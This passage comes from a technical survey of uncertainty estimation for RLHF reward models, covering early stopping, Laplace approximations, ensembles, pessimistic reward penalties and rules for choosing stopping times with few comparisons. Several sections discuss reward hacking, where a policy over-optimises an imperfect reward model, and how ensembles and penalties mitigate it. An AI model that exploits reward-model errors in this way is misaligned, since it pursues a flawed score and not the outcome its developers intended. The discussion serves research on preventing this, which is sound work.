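Stopped fits from many random starting points form a distribution that narrows as training continues. In *Early Stopping as Nonparametric Variational Inference*, Duvenaud, Maclaurin and Adams (2016) draw the starting points from the prior. The distribution therefore starts as the prior and, if the loss has a single minimum, shrinks to a point at convergence. Early stopping amounts to choosing the step at which the distribution best approximates the posterior, and an ordinary stopped fit is one draw from the distribution at that step.

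In their experiments, the descent uses only the likelihood, so the prior affects the result only through the starting points. A parameter that does not affect the likelihood never moves, so it keeps exactly its prior distribution, as Bayes' rule requires.

Least squares shows how accurate the cloud is elsewhere. In a direction with variance $s$, let the starting values be normal with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. At time $t$ the runs are normal with

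$$\text{mean} = \left(1-e^{-ts}\right)\hat b, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = e^{-ts}\,\tau$$

When the cloud's mean is at its best value, a fraction $f^*$ of the least-squares estimate, its standard deviation is $(1-f^*)\tau$. The posterior's standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-f^*}\,\tau$, so the cloud is too narrow whenever its mean is right. The table shows the widths at $t=5$ for 100 examples, a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 0.1.

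| Variance $s$ of the direction | Standard deviation of the posterior | Standard deviation of the stopped runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The spread of weights across early-stopped runs is far too narrow in directions where the data are informative, and nearly right elsewhere. Duvenaud and his co-authors describe the same problem in networks, where the distribution can collapse into thin filaments. This error is tolerable for a reward model, because most of the uncertainty lies in directions that the comparisons hardly test. A bigger problem is that most of a reward model's weights start from the same pretrained values in every run. Only the new output layer starts from random values, so the spread cannot reflect any uncertainty about the rest of the network.

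To choose the stopping point, Duvenaud and colleagues use a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. For a distribution $q$ over parameters $\theta$ and data $D$, it is

$$\log p(D) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D,\theta)\big] + S[q]$$

The first term measures how well the parameters fit the data and the prior. The second is the entropy of $q$, which measures its width. Descent usually improves the fit and reduces the entropy, and the bound is highest when $q$ is closest to the posterior in KL divergence. In the direction with $s=0.1$ above, the bound peaks on average at about $t=5$, while the best single estimate comes at about $t=7$.

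No formula gives the shape of the cloud for a neural network, but the cloud's entropy is easier to track. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size, each step changes the entropy by the average of $\log|\det(I-\alpha H)|$. For example, with a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the cloud becomes 10% narrower and its entropy falls by 0.105. Multiplying $H$ by random vectors estimates this change with little computation, so a single training run is enough to estimate the bound.

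On a dataset of Boston house prices, the bound and held-out performance peaked after about the same number of steps, although the bound used only the training data. The bound was less useful for choosing network size. With 50,000 handwritten digits, it began to fall beyond 30 hidden units, while 300 gave the best test likelihood. Duvenaud and colleagues also tried a modified descent that stops short of the optimum in directions with small gradients, which keeps the cloud wider. At moderate settings, this raised the bound but made predictions worse.

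The entropy also keeps falling as parameters converge, which lowers the bound even if predictions have stopped changing. *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, the earlier version of the paper, claims that the intermediate distributions aren't especially good approximations to the posterior, but are better than the single points that remain at convergence.

### A Gaussian around the fitted weights

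The Laplace approximation needs only one fit, run to the posterior mode. It then replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred there. The curvature of the loss sets the Gaussian's width, which is small in directions where a slight change in the weights would make the fit much worse.

This is practical for the last layer of a reward model. With features $\phi(x,y)$, feature differences $z_i$ and a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$ on each weight, the curvature and the uncertainty of an answer's reward are

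$$H = \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(w^\top z_i)\big(1-\sigma(w^\top z_i)\big)\,z_i z_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top H^{-1}\phi(x,y)}$$

Each comparison reduces the uncertainty along its own feature difference, and a comparison between answers with similar rewards reduces it more than one with a clear winner. If an answer's features point in a direction that no comparison has tested, its reward keeps the full uncertainty of the prior. For the three people who prefer answer A, the Gaussian has mean 0.88 and standard deviation 0.79, and it gives a 13% chance that B is better, close to the exact value of 12%.

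The number of entries in $H$ is the square of the number of weights, so $H$ is too large to compute for a whole language model. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, therefore compute it only for a final layer of about 512 parameters. Low-rank adapters are a compromise that leaves each pretrained matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so a matrix with 16.8 million entries can need as few as 65,536 trainable numbers. In 2024, Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to reward models with such adapters. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), the advantage of these Bayesian reward models is a penalty for uncertainty that comes directly from the posterior.

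### What goes wrong at a stopped point

The Laplace approximation depends on the fit having finished. Near any point $\theta_t$, the log posterior is approximately

$$\log p(\theta \mid D) \approx \text{constant} + g^\top(\theta-\theta_t) - \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_t)^\top H(\theta-\theta_t)$$

where $g$ is its gradient at $\theta_t$. At the posterior mode $g$ is zero, which leaves a Gaussian centred on the fitted weights. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the original derivation requires this. At a stopped point $g$ isn't zero, and the matching Gaussian is centred at $\theta_t + H^{-1}g$. Software that assumes convergence centres it at $\theta_t$ instead.

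The example of three unanimous choices, where the exact chance that B is better is 12%, shows how much this matters.

| Reward difference where the fit ended | Chance that B is better, ignoring the gradient | Chance that B is better, keeping the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35% | 13% |
| 0.88 (posterior mode) | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 30% |

Stopping the fit at 0.3 exaggerates the doubt about answer A. In the last row, a team trains without a prior until the reward difference reaches 3, and adds the prior only when computing the curvature. This leaves the team almost certain after three choices. The same can happen with adapters. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the method that centres the Gaussian on an adapter trained by maximum likelihood, and the prior affects only the Gaussian's width.

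Keeping the gradient fixes the problem in the first row, but $H^{-1}g$ is exactly one step of Newton's method, so this fix just continues the fit. When only the last layer trains, it is simpler to run the fit to convergence. A team can still stop the rest of the network early, freeze its features, and train the last layer to convergence under a stated prior. The uncertainty then covers the last layer's weights but not the features.

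Reaching a mode is harder when training the whole network. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) found that the assumptions of the linearised Laplace method interact poorly with stochastic optimisation and normalisation layers, both standard in language models. Even at a true mode, the approximation can underfit severely, and its width depends on how the network is parameterised.

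### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of trained reward models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. *RewardUQ* tests a version in which small networks on top of frozen features start from different random weights, and a penalty keeps each network's weights close to their starting values. A second penalty keeps the rewards centred on zero. Without it, one model could score every answer five points higher than another, and the measured uncertainty would be large even though the two models agreed on every comparison.

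Ensemble members don't automatically disagree by the right amount. Consider least squares where each member starts from a draw from the prior and converges with a penalty on its distance from that start. If the penalty has the correct strength, the members average to the posterior mean, but their standard deviation is $(1-f^*)\tau$. This is too small, by the same factor as for the stopped runs whose centre is right, because the members have different starting points but all fit the same noise.

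Giving each member its own copy of the data, with fresh noise added to the responses, corrects this. The variance across members becomes

$$(1-f^*)^2\tau^2 + f^{*2}v = \frac{\tau^2 v}{\tau^2+v}$$

which is exactly the posterior variance, where $v$ is again the variance of the least-squares estimate. Some reward-model ensembles do something similar by training each member on a different resample of the comparisons. With log loss the match is only approximate.

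Small ensembles also give poor estimates of how much their members disagree. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) calculate that a variance estimate from five members has a relative error of about 71%.

### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of low-rank adapters, a Laplace approximation on a linear last layer, and dropout applied to a DPO policy. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, so repeated predictions differ. The researchers tuned each method on about 62,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset and tested it on the RewardBench benchmark. They then repeated the training on datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

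They counted a prediction as confident if the uncertainty intervals around the two rewards didn't overlap. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $C_+$ the share of all predictions that are confident and right, and $C_-$ the share that are confident and wrong, the score is

$$\frac{C_+}{a+0.2(1-a)} - \frac{C_-}{(1-a)+0.2a}$$

A model that is always confident and is right on 80% of pairs scores 0.40. If it were confidently right on 50% of pairs, confidently wrong on 5%, and not confident on the rest, it would score 0.46.

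The Laplace approximation did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of output networks on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that rely on frozen features did much better with features from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than with features from a general language model. For a team with 300 comparisons, this suggests starting from an existing reward model, although the study's smallest training set was 200 times larger.

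Samplawski and colleagues used much smaller datasets, but for question answering rather than reward models. On a commonsense reasoning task with training sets of several sizes, Bayesian adapters gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary fine-tuning when data were scarce, and the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. In another experiment, they started with 10 training examples and added the 10 most informative ones each round. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had lower log loss than ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect Laplace was the exception because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

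They also found that temperature scaling was often competitive. It divides all of a model's logits by one number, chosen on held-out data, to correct the model's overall confidence. This is reasonable if a team only wants calibrated probabilities, but it scales every reward difference by the same factor, so it can't distinguish the familiar answer that scores 1.5 from the unfamiliar one.

### Learning a distribution during training

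Variational reward models fit a distribution from the start instead of adding one afterwards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as $r = \theta^\top\Phi$, where $\theta$ describes how strongly an answer shows each factor and $\Phi$ gives each factor's value across all answers. Both have gamma priors, which allow only positive values and push most of them towards zero. The hope is that a factor such as length will separate from the others and that the prior will then suppress it. Training maximises the likelihood minus a penalty for distributions that move away from these priors.

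Other variational models infer what a particular user wants from a few examples. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* puts a few comparisons in the model's input and does not update its weights. For a new pair of answers, the network outputs a beta distribution over the probability that the first is preferred. The distribution's mean $\mu$ is the usual logistic function of a reward difference, and a second output $\tau$ sets its concentration. Training penalises the distribution's KL divergence from a uniform prior with weight $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons in the input.

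The paper proves that the loss for a single training comparison is lowest at

$$\mu = \frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda}, \qquad \tau = 2+\frac{N}{\lambda}$$

With one demonstration and $\lambda=1$, $\mu$ is 2/3, the Bayesian prediction after one success under a uniform prior. The main experiments use $\lambda=0.1$, which counts the choice ten times and raises $\mu$ to 0.92. With eight demonstrations and the same $\lambda$, $\mu$ is 0.99. The optimal $\tau$ depends only on $N$ and $\lambda$, so it is the same for a pair that closely resembles the demonstrations and for one that doesn't. $\tau$ is therefore a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty, although a trained network may not reach the optimum.

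Accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. A conventional Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2% without any demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore help most when a user's preferences differ from those in ordinary training data. To test this, the researchers reversed a share of the demonstrations and checked whether the model reversed the same share of its choices on new pairs. On a safety dataset with 32 demonstrations, the average gap between the two shares was 0.10, against 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained with the same kind of demonstrations. Without the KL penalty the gap was 0.25, so the improvement came from the prior rather than from predicting a distribution.

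### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A measure of uncertainty can make a small number of labels more useful by guiding which answers to compare. Cercola and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model based on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and used a last-layer Laplace approximation to choose pairs of answers for labelling. They drew a reward function from the posterior and used the answer it scored highest as the first of the pair. The second was either another strong candidate, the answer whose chance of beating the first was most uncertain, or one chosen by balancing these two criteria. Another reward model supplied the labels in place of a human.

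After 1,400 comparisons, accuracy on new pairs was 56.1% with random selection and between 57.7% and 59.7% with the Bayesian methods, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, it was 54.9% with random selection and 63.5% with the best Bayesian setting. The larger experiment was run only once, and random selection scored lower in it than with 1,400 comparisons, so chance may account for part of the difference.

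The best setting with 3,500 comparisons always chose a strong rival and never the most uncertain one. Cercola and colleagues attribute this to exploration becoming less useful as the model's uncertainty falls. Comparing good answers with one another may also be more informative than comparing random ones, a benefit that wouldn't require a posterior. They note that the original 2017 work on learning from human preferences chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement, which made results worse on some tasks.

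### Marking down uncertain answers

During policy training, the usual way to apply uncertainty is pessimism, which lowers the score of an answer in proportion to the doubt about it. If an answer's reward has posterior mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a pessimistic score is

$$\tilde r = \mu - k\,\sigma^2$$

Early stopping only keeps a rarely compared answer near its starting reward, whereas pessimism can move it below well-tested answers. In the earlier three-answer example, the answer with a single lucky win came first under a prior with standard deviation 1. Subtracting the posterior variance from each reward puts the well-tested answer back in first place.

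Hahami and colleagues derive the size of the penalty from a game. An adversary may replace the posterior with any other distribution of rewards, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest value that the adversary can achieve is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

For a Gaussian posterior, this score equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. As $\beta$ grows, the score approaches the ordinary mean, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward the posterior allows. For an ensemble, that is the lowest score from any member. Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as separate rules in 2024.

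The Gaussian formula can be very inaccurate when the ensemble members' scores fall into separate groups. Suppose eight of ten members score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1. With $\beta=5$, both formulas give 1.24. With $\beta=0.2$, the exact formula gives −0.68, while the Gaussian formula gives −2.6, which is lower than any member's score.

If the posterior is correct and the aim is to maximise expected reward minus the usual KL penalty on the policy, only the posterior mean of the reward matters. Bayesian reasoning alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism, which lowers the score when the reward is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues show that another Bayesian derivation raises the score for uncertainty instead.

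The best argument for pessimism is that real posteriors are imperfect and policies are optimised hard for high scores. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on 50 familiar answers and 1 on 50 unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar answer will almost certainly get the top score, which will overstate its quality by about 2.2 on average. A correct posterior mean would already have shrunk the unreliable scores, but a penalty gives some protection when the model hasn't shrunk them enough.

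The protection also lowers the scores of new kinds of answers that really are better. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a milder rule that gives answers with uncertain scores less weight in policy training, so that these scores, whether high or low, change the policy less.

### Evidence that this limits over-optimisation

Most of the direct evidence comes from ensembles. According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking, another name for over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2024, both for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of several answers, though in the words of their title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. They also found that taking the ensemble's minimum score can do worse than taking its mean if the ensemble is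 small or its members are too alike.

Duan and colleagues report that their variational model, one of the newer methods, substantially reduces over-optimisation. Its sparse prior also changes which features the reward depends on, so the benefit may not come from the model's estimates of where the reward is uncertain.

*RewardUQ* deliberately left out policy training, and Cercola and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the reward model. The in-context model, however, was used to train a policy on mathematics problems. That policy solved 53.8% of a test set, compared with 51.4% for one trained on a conventional reward model and 50.4% for one trained on an exact check of the final answer. When the in-context model was trained with a stronger KL penalty, the policy's score fell to 50.2%. These figures measure final performance, which is only indirect evidence about over-optimisation.

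### Shared errors and wrong models

Ensemble members usually train on the same comparisons and start from the same pretrained network, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If labellers preferred the longer answer in nearly all of 300 comparisons, every member may learn to reward length, and they will all give a very long, empty answer a high score. Suppose the error they share has a standard deviation of 1 and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The spread of their scores will then be about 0.3, and adding members will only make the estimate of that spread more precise.

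A posterior over the last layer's weights has a similar limitation. It treats the features as fixed, so if the policy exploits the reward model in a way that the hidden state barely reflects, the answer's features resemble those of an ordinary answer and the estimated uncertainty about its reward stays low.

The posterior is also conditional on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. Suppose 60% of people strongly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. After 1,000 comparisons by different people, the posterior for the reward difference will be centred near 0.41 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. It puts nearly all its probability on a mild preference for A, which nobody holds. More comparisons make the posterior narrower without revealing the mistake.

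When there are few comparisons, the uncertainty depends heavily on the prior, as the estimate does. After three choices that all favour A, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 3 cuts the chance that B is better from 12% to about 3%. Hahami and colleagues stress that a pessimistic score is useful only if the variance used to compute it reflects real ignorance. Held-out comparisons can test whether it does, but only for familiar kinds of answers.

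## Choosing when to stop with few comparisons

Early stopping improves a fit only if the team stops at roughly the right time, and many of the results that support it assume this time is known. The theorems on logistic regression, for instance, use stopping times that depend on the true weights. A team with 200 comparisons has to estimate the stopping time from those comparisons, and any it sets aside for this can't be used for training.

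### Held-out loss and patience

The usual rule is to hold out some comparisons, test the model on them after every epoch and stop when its score no longer improves. Because the scores are noisy, one bad epoch is weak evidence that the model has stopped improving. Practitioners therefore choose a number of epochs, called the patience, and stop when that many pass without a new best score. They then restore the checkpoint, or saved copy of the parameters, that scored best.

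The score therefore determines both which checkpoint to keep and when training ends. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) tested these two uses separately with classifiers trained on 26 tabular and two image datasets, and found no score that was best in every setting. When training ran for the full number of epochs, choosing a checkpoint afterwards by the metric of interest, such as accuracy, often worked at least as well as choosing by a validation loss. When the same metric also decided when to stop, it could do worse than a loss.

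A likely reason is that accuracy on a small held-out set changes in large steps. With 40 comparisons, each step is 2.5 percentage points, so a patience rule can stop training while accuracy is flat but the model is still improving. A team with a few hundred comparisons can avoid this by training to the end and choosing the checkpoint afterwards, since a full run takes little compute.

### What 40 held-out comparisons can detect

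Suppose the team holds out 40 of its 200 comparisons and measures an accuracy of 70%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/40}$, or about 7 percentage points. If the team tested two checkpoints on separate sets of this size, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 10 points.

Testing both checkpoints on the same 40 comparisons is less noisy, because only the comparisons on which they pick different winners affect the difference. If they disagree on a share $q$, the standard error is about $\sqrt{q/40}$, which is still a large 5 points for $q=10\%$. Even if the later checkpoint is right on all four disagreements, four fair coin flips would all land the same way one time in eight. Reducing the standard error to 1 point at this rate of disagreement would take 1,000 held-out comparisons.

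Log loss makes better use of the same data because it also reflects changes in confidence. Suppose people prefer the first answer 73% of the time in every pair. One checkpoint has the correct reward difference of 1, and a later one has $1+\Delta$. Their expected accuracy is identical, but their log losses differ. With forty comparisons, the measured difference in log loss has a standard error of about $0.07\Delta$. The true difference is roughly $0.1\Delta^2$ when $\Delta$ is small, so it shrinks faster than the standard error as the checkpoints get closer. The true difference equals the standard error at about $\Delta=0.8$, where the later checkpoint predicts 86% instead of 73%, so forty comparisons can barely detect this much overconfidence.

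Overconfidence of this size raises log loss by about 0.055. For comparison, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) used 1,812 human preferences to test two models of how people choose. The models had log losses of 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.69 for guessing. Differences this small may not matter to the policy, since *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that minor variation in validation loss did not predict which reward models were robust to over-optimisation.

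Log loss can be a misleading guide to when to stop late in training, when the model makes confident mistakes. With 40 held-out comparisons, getting one wrong by a reward difference of 10 adds 0.25 to the average loss. One mislabelled pair can therefore determine the stopping point, even if the model's ranking of other answers is still improving.

### Keeping related comparisons together

A random split is misleading when comparisons share answers, as they do when a labeller ranks several answers to one prompt. Training a model on A over B and B over C in effect also trains it to prefer A to C, even if that comparison is held out. The held-out loss can therefore keep falling while the model memorises individual answers, so training stops too late. Putting all comparisons for a prompt on the same side of the split prevents this.

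If the reward model has to work for people who supplied no labels, the training and validation sets also need different annotators. Otherwise, one annotator's preference for long answers would appear in both sets and look like a general preference. If the reward model only has to capture one person's taste, only the prompts need to differ between the sets.

Related comparisons also carry less information than independent ones. Suppose the 40 held-out comparisons come from four annotators, with ten each, and the model's successes on the same annotator's comparisons have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the measured accuracy is then $1+9\times0.1=1.9$ times as large as it would be if the comparisons were independent. The standard error rises from 7 to 10 points, the same as with only 21 independent comparisons.

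### Cross-validation and retraining

Training on 160 comparisons instead of 200 also makes the fit noisier, raising the variance of the estimates by about 25% in least squares. The team can recover the loss by choosing a stopping point on the split and then retraining on all 200. It should keep the same number of epochs rather than the same number of steps, because the best stopping time grows in proportion to $n$, as does the number of steps per epoch if the batch size is fixed. The stopping time grows this way because it matches a ridge penalty through $t=1/\lambda$, and the best penalty is proportional to $1/n$.

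Cross-validation makes better use of the data because all 200 comparisons help to choose the stopping point. The team divides the comparisons into, say, five groups, trains five models that each leave out one group, and averages their held-out losses after each epoch. The standard error of a measured accuracy of 70% then falls to about 3 points. This figure is approximate because the five models share most of their training data.

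Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024), in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent*, warn that single splits and cross-validation with five or ten groups can be badly biased when there are about as many features as examples. Leaving out one example at a time mostly avoids this bias. For least squares, they prove that its estimate tracks the error on new data throughout gradient descent, so in large datasets it chooses a stopping time about as good as the best one. The proof assumes independent examples, so a team with several comparisons per prompt would need to leave out whole prompts.

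Leaving out one example at a time requires many fits, and statisticians have a popular shortcut called generalised cross-validation. It needs only one fit, whose training error it corrects for flexibility:

$$\frac{\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2/n}{(1-\mathrm{tr}(H)/n)^2}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix that turns the responses $y$ into the fitted values $\hat y$. Earlier work found that the shortcut is accurate for ridge regression, even with many features. Patil and colleagues proved that it fails for gradient descent at almost every stopping time, even when the true relationship is linear and the features are independent. Ridge therefore has a practical advantage in least squares, because the shortcut is reliable for tuning its penalty.

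### Stopping when the misfit matches the noise

Another approach uses every example for training and stops when the model fits the data about as closely as the noise allows. In *Early stopping and penalized likelihood*, Gelman described a version that stops when the chi-squared discrepancy between data and model falls below its expected value. Even the true parameters would leave a misfit about as large as the noise, so a model that fits much more closely must be partly fitting the noise. Gelman noted that this method sets the amount of regularisation differently from a fixed prior.

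Researchers on inverse problems call this the discrepancy principle and trace it to the mathematician Morozov. With $n$ examples and noise of typical size $\delta$, they stop at the first step where

$$\lVert y-X\beta\rVert \le C\sqrt{n}\,\delta$$

for a safety factor $C$ above 1. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2016), in *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems*, bounded the error of such rules relative to that of the best possible stopping iteration. Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, extended the theory to stochastic gradient descent. Under conditions on the step size and the signal, the error at the stopping point falls at the best possible rate as the noise shrinks, and the expected number of steps is within a constant factor of the ideal. The rule doesn't need to know how large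 or smooth the signal is. But randomness in the steps keeps the misfit up, so with $C$ only just above 1 the run may stop much too late or not at all.

The rule needs the noise level or an estimate of it, as *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms* (2020) points out. For choices between answers, the equivalent of the noise level is the log loss of the true probabilities, which depends on how evenly people are divided over each pair. Agreement between labellers gives only a rough idea of this loss. The InstructGPT labellers' agreement rate of 72.6% could mean that people split 84 to 16 on every pair, which would put the target loss at 0.45, or that they are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, which would put it at 0.38. Even if the team knew the first description was right, the loss of the true probabilities on 200 particular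 comparisons would have a standard error of about 0.04.

### A rule computed from the features

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Early Stopping and Non-parametric Regression*, derived a rule for least squares that balances estimated variance against a bound on the bias. In the notation used for gradient flow, where $s_i$ is the variance of the training data along direction $i$, the rule stops just before

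$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i \min(1,\,t s_i) \;>\; \frac{1}{4e^2\,t}$$

The left side measures the noise that the fit has absorbed. Each direction adds more noise as training proceeds, up to $\sigma^2/n$ once $ts_i$ reaches 1. The right side is proportional to a bound on the squared bias, and this bound falls as training continues.

The responses affect the stopping time only through the estimate of $\sigma^2$, so the prior implied by the stopped fit depends on them much less than if the team had used a held-out loss to decide when to stop. The rule still needs an assumption about the size of the signal, because its bound on the bias holds only if the true function has a norm of at most 1. This assumption plays much the same role as the width of a prior.

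Raskutti and colleagues tested the rule on a V-shaped function with noise of variance 1, using between 10 and 300 examples and 10,000 trials at each size. They compared it with a rule that held out half the data and one that used Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which predicts the error from the training data, the noise variance and the amount of shrinkage. Above 50 examples, the new rule had a lower error than either.

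The comparison put the hold-out method at a disadvantage, because that method set aside half the data, did not retrain and stopped the first time the held-out error rose. Raskutti and colleagues also caution that their rule assumes the true function belongs to a known class, and that competing methods might be more robust if it doesn't.

### Rules based on gradients and predictions

Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, look for the point at which the gradient is mostly noise. The average gradient over 200 comparisons is an estimate of the gradient over all the comparisons that people might make. Once it is no larger than sampling error alone would produce, further steps are probably fitting the sample. With $M$ examples and $D$ parameters, the rule is to stop when

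$$1-\frac{M}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{g_k^2}{v_k} \;>\; 0$$

where $g_k$ is the average gradient for parameter $k$ and $v_k$ is its variance across examples.

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. If the reward difference is the only parameter and starts at zero, the rule stops the fit when the predicted share is within one standard error of the observed share, at about 65%, which is sensible shrinkage. But if only three people compare the answers and all prefer A, the three comparisons have identical gradients, so the variance is zero and the rule never stops the fit. The rule therefore fails in the simplest case where a fit without a prior has no finite solution.

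Mahsereci and colleagues tried the gradient rule on 200 breast-cancer cases described by 496 features. When they held out 60 cases, the loss on those cases fell throughout training and so gave no stopping point. With the gradient rule, they could train on all 200 cases. The rule stopped training a little early, but the model's test loss was still lower than the lowest reached by the model trained on 140 cases.

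The rule assumes that the model passes through a better point on its way to convergence. When Mahsereci and colleagues chose starting weights from which the model could not overfit, the rule still stopped training too soon. The same could happen to a reward model whose pretrained weights are already a good starting point.

*Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping* (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2021) measures the distance between the gradients of two small batches. If the distance grows, each step may be fitting features of one batch that the other doesn't share. On a small dataset of knee scans, stopping by this measure gave slightly better results than five-fold cross-validation.

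The patience setting mattered much more than the choice between cross-validation and the new rule. Each model's score was the chance that it would rank a scan with a given problem above one without it. For detecting abnormal scans, stopping once the measure had risen in any five epochs gave 71.0% with cross-validation and 72.7% with the new rule. Waiting for five consecutive rises gave 87.4% and 88.1%. Waiting longer could also improve ranking but worsen calibration. For torn ligaments, it raised the new rule's score from 81.8% to 91.5% but increased its test loss from 0.84 to 1.14.

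A poor stopping rule can be worse than no early stopping. Forouzesh and Thiran trained a network on handwritten digits with half the labels randomised. Its test error was 25.7% without early stopping, 17.9% with stopping based on cross-validation, and 35.7% with stopping based on the angle between gradients.

Changes in the model's predictions on the training set can also help decide when to stop. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, look for the point during training where these predictions change least. They found that this point usually comes before the model fits many wrong labels. The marginal-likelihood bound of Duvenaud and colleagues also needs no held-out data.

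### Learning from earlier annotators

Tuning the strength of a prior on the same 200 comparisons is no easier than tuning a stopping time. Each is a single number that controls shrinkage, and a held-out set too small to distinguish two checkpoints is also too small to distinguish two similar penalties. A prior avoids this problem only if its strength is based on something other than these comparisons. If the team has already fitted reward models for twenty other annotators, it can centre the prior on the average of their coefficients and set its width from their spread.

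The stopping time for a new person can also be chosen using data from earlier people. In *Practical Fine-Tuning of Autoregressive Models on Limited Handwritten Texts*, Kohút and Hradiš (2025) adapted a text-recognition model to 27 writers, using between 1 and 256 transcribed lines from each. One of their stopping rules takes the number of epochs from earlier writers, while others use four-fold cross-validation or stop when the training error reaches zero. For reward models, twenty earlier annotators with 40 held-out comparisons each would provide 800 comparisons for choosing a shared stopping time. An accuracy of 70% measured on those comparisons would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

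A shared stopping time is less useful if people differ a lot. In the handwriting study, adapting the smaller model to 64 lines reduced the share of misread characters from 8.3% to 2.8% for one writer, but only from 6.8% to 6.5% for another.

### Rules for data that arrive in small batches

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare samples of a policy's recent behaviour, developers update the reward model and train the policy on it, and the cycle repeats. The reward model may need many updates on a few hundred comparisons, so developers rely on automatic rules to decide when to stop each update.

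In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) adjusted a ridge penalty instead of a stopping time. They trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and held out a fraction $1/e$, about 37%, for each. They adjusted the penalty to keep the held-out loss 10% to 50% above the training loss. If three reward models have independent held-out sets, only about 5% of the comparisons are missing from all three training sets. The target range is wide enough to tolerate a noisy held-out loss, but the best penalty may fall outside it.

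Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Predicted probabilities then stay between 5% and 95%, so no single comparison can add more than 3.0 to the summed log loss. This limits how much mislabelled pairs can affect training and validation.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* uses only the training loss to decide when to stop. Training ends after three consecutive changes in the loss of less than 10%, or after 256 epochs on the smallest data source. According to the paper, demonstrations need few epochs while preferences may need more, so no fixed number of epochs suits every mixture of the two.

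This rule depends heavily on the step size. We can see this by applying plain gradient descent to the mean log loss for the three people who all prefer answer A. With a step size of 0.1, even the first step changes the loss by less than 10%, so training stops after three steps, when the model predicts that 54% of people prefer A. With a step size of 1, training stops after twelve steps, when the model predicts 92%. The posterior mode under the standard normal prior gives 71%.

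The paper also tried its rule on a competing method. On a simulated lunar lander, the rule gave a better final score than any of four fixed numbers of epochs, but on a simulated ant it gave the worst score of the five. Each round of training continues from the previous round's weights, so a comparison from the first of the eight rounds can be used in all eight. The rule limits how far training goes in each round, but not how often the model trains on the earliest comparisons.

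Some developers instead stop when the model matches the labels on a set share of its training comparisons. If 32 of 200 labels (16%) are wrong, a threshold of 97% lets the model disagree with only 6 labels, so it must reproduce at least 26 of the mistakes before training can stop. A threshold near 84% would be more reasonable, but setting it requires an estimate of the error rate, just as the discrepancy principle requires the noise level.

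## How many passes over the data reward models tolerate

Choosing a stopping point carefully only helps if further training makes a reward model worse. Most developers never find out whether it does, because they stop after one epoch. The few who have trained for longer report results ranging from collapse in the second epoch to no visible harm after the fifth. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what each team measured and how much training an epoch contained.

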